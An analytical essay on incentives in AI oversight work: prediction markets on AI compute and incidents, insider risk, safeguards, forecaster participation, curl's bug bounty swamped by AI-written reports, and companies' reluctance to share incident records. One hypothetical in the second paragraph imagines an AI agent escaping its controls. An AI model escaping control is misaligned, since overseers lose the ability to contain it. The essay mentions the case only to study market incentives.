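Other traders have reason to leave if they think insiders are present. On an exchange without a subsidy, they lose the money that insiders win. In a subsidised market, the sponsor pays the insider, but the insider may take the reward first. If there is an even chance that an engineer has already corrected the price, the expected value of the analyst's research falls from $964 to about $482. Organisers could therefore lose the honest researchers they hoped to attract while still hearing from insiders only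 occasionally.

Markets on the number of AI incidents carry a further risk, because an insider could profit from harm. In a hypothetical case, an engineer who discovers that an AI agent has escaped its controls could make more money by quietly buying contracts before telling anyone, or by doing nothing to prevent a second incident. The delay alone could be dangerous, and a regulator that funded the market would find it hard to defend rewarding that delay.

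### Safeguards

Position limits, which cap how much each person can bet, make manipulation harder but also reduce the reward for research. In the 10^26 FLOP market, a $500 limit would prevent one trader from raising the price from 50% to more than about 55%, but it would also cut the analyst's expected profit from $964 to about $264. Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that even a five-point push can last for weeks.

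Limits require identity checks, because otherwise one person could open several accounts. Kalshi compares traders' names with lists of campaign staff and searches employment records and social media. In June 2026, according to Sidley, a leading platform announced that some users would have to verify their employer before trading in high-risk markets. Such checks should stop careless insiders, but an engineer can still ask a friend to place the bet. AI companies could help by giving exchanges a confidential list of staff with access to sensitive information, although the list would be valuable to spies and recruiters.

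A larger subsidy makes a price more expensive to move. With b at $5,000, a developer whose model is above the threshold loses about $4,900 by pushing the price from 80% to 30%. With b at $52,000, the loss is about $51,000. But the larger subsidy also raises an insider's maximum profit from about $3,500 to $36,000, and gives everyone more reason to influence the resolver. A sponsor should therefore spend more only after dealing with identity checks and resolution.

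Using several resolvers protects against one bad decision if they are independent. If each of three independent resolvers has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. Three resolvers who all look up Epoch AI's estimate offer no such protection. For a market on the best model, an organiser could combine several benchmarks run by different groups, test the public version of each model, and keep some of the test questions secret. Nobody with money in the market should vote on its outcome.

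An independent forecast published next to the price may be the cheapest safeguard. Traders can compare the price with it, and prices corrected faster in the Manifold markets that had a counterpart on Metaculus. Officials can also treat a disagreement between the forecast and the price as a warning. Averaging the price over a week would remove brief spikes but not lasting distortions, since three-quarters of the gap in the Manifold experiment remained after seven days.

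## Evidence on participants who leave when work is shifted to them

Identity checks, position limits and extra resolvers all create work, which an organiser can shift onto participants or reviewers. Suppose a regulator asks 40 outside forecasters for a single number, the training compute of an AI model, which takes each of them ten minutes. It then asks for a written estimation model with sources, which takes four hours. The regulator gets better evidence with less work for its own analysts, but if a forecaster's time is worth $100 an hour, the cost of taking part has risen from about $17 to $400. If the fee is still $20, most forecasters would do better to leave.

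Volunteers can also leave when they have to check hundreds of bug reports, companies when records of their own failures could help people sue them, and traders when they keep losing to insiders. It is hard to show that the burden drove them away, because organisers rarely vary the workload at random and see who stays.

### Who agrees to forecast

Most accuracy figures describe people who kept forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, recruited thousands of volunteers. A 2015 analysis by Barbara Mellers and colleagues covered 743 of them, who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, about 200 each. An organiser can learn little from this about volunteers who would stop after ten. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked for written arguments as well as numbers, but none were randomly excused from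 the writing, so the results can't show whether it put people off.

LEAP, the regular survey of AI experts, shows more clearly who joins. For each field, Murphy and colleagues list the experts they could have recruited and the number who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Field | Experts on the list | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
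| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The true response rates may be higher, because the organisers sampled at random from some of the largest sources. Another 59 experts brought the total to 339, and most of them probably joined because a colleague recommended them.

People at the leading AI labs were especially hard to recruit. They made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded, so they took part at about 40% of the rate of everyone else. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't recover what the missing lab staff know, and only 20 of the 339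 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The organisers invited 67 superforecasters, and about 60 joined. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, while the median expert spent 44, and 47% of superforecasters' written explanations ran to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. So a long task doesn't put everyone off. But superforecasters have already stuck with forecasting for years, and the experts may have ignored the invitation for reasons unrelated to the workload, such as never having heard of the organisers.

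At $100 an hour, 44 minutes of an expert's time is worth about $73. LEAP covers part of that cost by paying people to take part and rewarding accurate forecasts.

Some technical questions on open platforms attract very few people. Metaculus's FrontierMath question had 15 forecasters, and Manifold's GPT-5 market had 17 traders. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, which runs a yearly forecasting contest, said they skipped eight questions, some on US politics and some highly technical, partly because they couldn't find a prediction market to copy within seconds. Another said they used to love the contest, but it felt like work now that forecasting was their job. These are anecdotes, but the first suggests that some of the people who do answer may have done no research.

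### Small payments

Offering participants a little money for added work sometimes backfires. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions of the kind used in IQ tests. Everyone received a flat fee, and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
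| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

They found a similar pattern among pupils who went door to door collecting for charity. Pairs who received no commission collected an average of 239 shekels, those on a 1% commission 154, and those on 10% 219. People offered a very small payment may start to see the task as a badly paid job rather than a favour.

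Later tests have had mixed results. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) asked Swedish students to take the health examination required of new blood donors. An offer of about $7 cut the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30%, but had no significant effect on men. When women could give the money to charity instead, 53% agreed. In a much larger experiment, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) had almost 10,000 online workers score points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers with no bonus averaged 1,521 points, while those who earned one cent per 1,000 points averaged 1,883, although the bonus came to less than two cents.

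The tiny bonus may have done no harm in the key-pressing task because people don't press keys out of goodwill. Volunteers who help a regulator are more like the charity collectors, so the regulator should probably pay them adequately, pay them nothing, or let them donate the fee, as Valsorda did with his bounty on the elliptic curve seeds.

### curl's bug bounty

The best-documented case of a burden on reviewers is curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, including on phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws, and for most of the programme's life a donor-funded scheme called the Internet Bug Bounty covered the rewards. Finding a flaw usually took skill and a lot of time, so the finder did most of the work. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, by the project's founder Daniel Stenberg, the programme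 produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or about $1,150 each, not counting the cost of reviewers' time.

AI then made it possible to write reports with very little effort. Until 2024, about 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, and many of the rest were long, plausible and false. Stenberg wrote that year that three or four people worked on each report, typically for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours.

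Suppose reviewers spend a total of two hours on each report and their time is worth $100 an hour. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends about $1,300 worth of time for each vulnerability it confirms. If 5% are real, it spends $4,000 worth. The first figure is probably too high, because the team used to dismiss the worst reports within minutes. The Internet Bug Bounty gave the project a share of its money for each flaw, probably no more than about $300 for an average one. By 2025 the maintainers were therefore bearing most of the programme's cost.

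LWN reports that the project tried milder measures first. Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and the project stopped paying on 31 January 2026.

Reports fell at first, and in late February Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood of reports had largely stopped. The relief was brief, as the table shows. The April figures come from his weekly email of 11 April and daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, and the November figures come from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

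| Period | Reward? | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 6 or 7 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | 5% |
| Early 2026 | No | Over twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | No | 45 at once | 11% |

The new reports were mostly accurate. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. But a good report takes longer to check than a bad one, and according to his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, each takes hours or even days. In one week that month, about ten arrived each day. If each required four hours of work, the team would have needed five people working full time, and most of its members have other jobs.

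Even mostly accurate reports can make a participant consider leaving, as Anthropic's batch shows. Its scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 reports of vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The fix suggested in the last report would have created the flaw that the report described. Most of the findings were real, but Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if they remained this trivial. When another 25 arrived in early December, the team postponed them until after its next release.

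### Did the money cause the flood?

Stenberg suspected that rewards were a large part of the explanation, but his own evidence is mixed. Ruby, Node.js and Rails also paid bounties but saw no meaningful rise in reports over the same year. In February, curl dropped its reward and at the same time moved from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March without the reward, and the volume of reports soon passed its 2025 level, so money can't have been the main reason for the volume by then. Ending the reward may have helped to get rid of the invented reports, but AI tools were also improving, and one project's history isn't enough to separate the two effects.

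Google's experience gives some support to Stenberg's suspicion. Google was still paying for reports of flaws in its open-source software when it stopped accepting most of them on 1 October 2026. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Invented reports had nearly vanished months earlier at curl, which had stopped paying. However, Google and curl may define "invalid" differently, and Google's programme covers many more projects.

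The computer scientist Donald Knuth has a similar problem with almost no money involved. He has long credited the first reader to find an error in some of his books with $2.56 at a fictional bank. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November until he had updated his lists of known errors. AI had let readers send reports faster than he could read them, and most recent ones repeated errors others had already found, which greed is unlikely to explain given the small reward.

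Other programmes have also cut back, for various reasons:

- Node.js stopped paying because the Internet Bug Bounty had paused, and its announcement stresses that this was not the project's decision. HackerOne, which ran the fund, said that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to an article on longform.social.
- GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026, as Hale reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).
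- The small company MakePlans closed its bounty, citing automated scans, AI-written reports and people who ignored follow-up questions.

### How reviewers withdraw

curl's maintainers mostly stayed, but they reduced what they offered. In July 2026 they refused all vulnerability reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes almost immediate relief and a return to work that the reports had crowded out. The team kept supporting paying customers during the break, but no new company signed up, so the threat of losing the service raised no money. The team also feared an avalanche when it reopened. Seven reports came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability.

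A member of the security team stepped down in October, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, plan to leave in April 2027. Stenberg gives no reason for either departure in his email, so they are weak evidence that reports cause people to leave.

From 26 October, curl made all but the most serious reports public so that outsiders could help. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) concedes that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws. By late November the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Some of them came because the public reports gave them something to work on, though AI tools had also made contributing easier. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work, and each contributor may have only two proposed changes open at once.

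### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Companies know more about their own AI failures than any outside database records, but they rarely share the details. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, attributes this mainly to legal liability. People who sue a company for damages have to show harm, and they can demand the company's incident records, which document harms. An engineer's careful account of what went wrong could therefore cost the employer a lot of money. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending.

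Many companies instead keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which they don't call incidents. McGregor thinks governments have held back for a related reason: officials have shared information about security flaws for decades with little opposition, but powerful companies will resist a public list of harms that could increase their liability.

McGregor's explanation is convincing, but he bases it on eight years of experience and conversations, with no survey of companies or comparison between places with different liability rules. Fear of bad publicity or the work of writing the reports would also explain the companies' silence.

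The database's operators also pay for other people's use of it. It had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and in one month they downloaded the equivalent of almost 80,000 complete copies. In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor reports that hosting costs rose sharply in December 2025. He doubts that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance, so the operators are seeking sponsors among firms that sell AI safety and compliance services. Sponsors get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship may keep the database running, but these firms can sell more when AI looks dangerous, so the editors should keep them out of decisions about what counts as an incident.

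### Market makers and better-informed traders

A market maker offers to buy and sell a contract at any time and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose it buys "yes" contracts on a model's training compute for 49 cents and sells them for 51. It earns about a cent on each trade with people who don't know the answer. When an engineer who knows the answer is yes buys a contract worth $1 for 51 cents, the market maker loses 49 cents. If one trader in ten knows the answer, the market maker loses an average of four cents per trade.

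Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1985. In the example, the market maker breaks even by buying at 45 cents and selling at 55. If half the traders are insiders, it has to buy at 25 and sell at 75. Uninformed traders then have little reason to stay. As they leave, the share of insiders rises and the gap between the two prices widens until trading stops.

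Stock markets provide evidence for the first part of this process. Charles Lee, Belinda Mucklow and Mark Ready found in 1993 that the gap between buying and selling prices widened and the number of shares on offer fell just before companies announced their earnings, when better-informed traders are a particular danger to market makers. Insiders may also drive market makers out of prediction markets on AI, but those markets may be thin because few people want to bet on training compute.

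Hanson's logarithmic market avoids the problem because its automated market maker can't leave, though the sponsor who covers the losses may decide not to fund another market.

### Remedies

A refundable deposit discourages people who submit weak reports in bulk. With a reward of $1,150 and a 5% chance of success, a report that takes no effort to write is worth about $58 on average. A deposit of about $61, forfeited when the report is wrong, would reduce that expected gain to zero. Someone with a 50% chance of being right would still expect to gain about $545. But Stenberg rejected a fee because international payments and disputed charges create more work, and because it would put off some honest reporters. A deposit would also do little to limit the number of correct reports, since the organiser would have to refund them.

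Demanding stronger proof has the same limit. According to daily.dev, Google began earlier in 2026 to require evidence such as a reproduction of the flaw or an accepted fix. It still had to stop taking most reports in October.

Paying reviewers deals with the burden directly. If a regulator offers $20,000 for a document about training compute and receives 500 submissions that each take two hours to check, the review costs $100,000 at $100 an hour, five times the prize. The regulator should budget for this before announcing the reward, and close the bounty when the money for review runs out. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given $12.5 million for AI tools that help open-source maintainers sort AI-written reports. These tools could save a lot of time, but someone still has to make the final decision.

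For scarce experts, a retainer may work better than a fee for each answer. Keeping ten chip specialists on call for five hours a month each would cost $60,000 a year at $100 an hour. They would be paid whether or not a question resolved, and the regulator could ask for written models without asking for unpaid work. The evidence is indirect, since no experiment has compared retainers with prizes for technical estimates of AI.

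A company won't sell records that could cost it far more in court. McGregor suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability, but outsiders still couldn't count the incidents. US hospitals have a more useful arrangement under a 2005 law, which generally makes the safety reports they prepare for approved outside organisations off limits in lawsuits but keeps ordinary medical records available. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of an incident but leave the underlying logs open to the courts, so that people harmed by the system could still prove their case.
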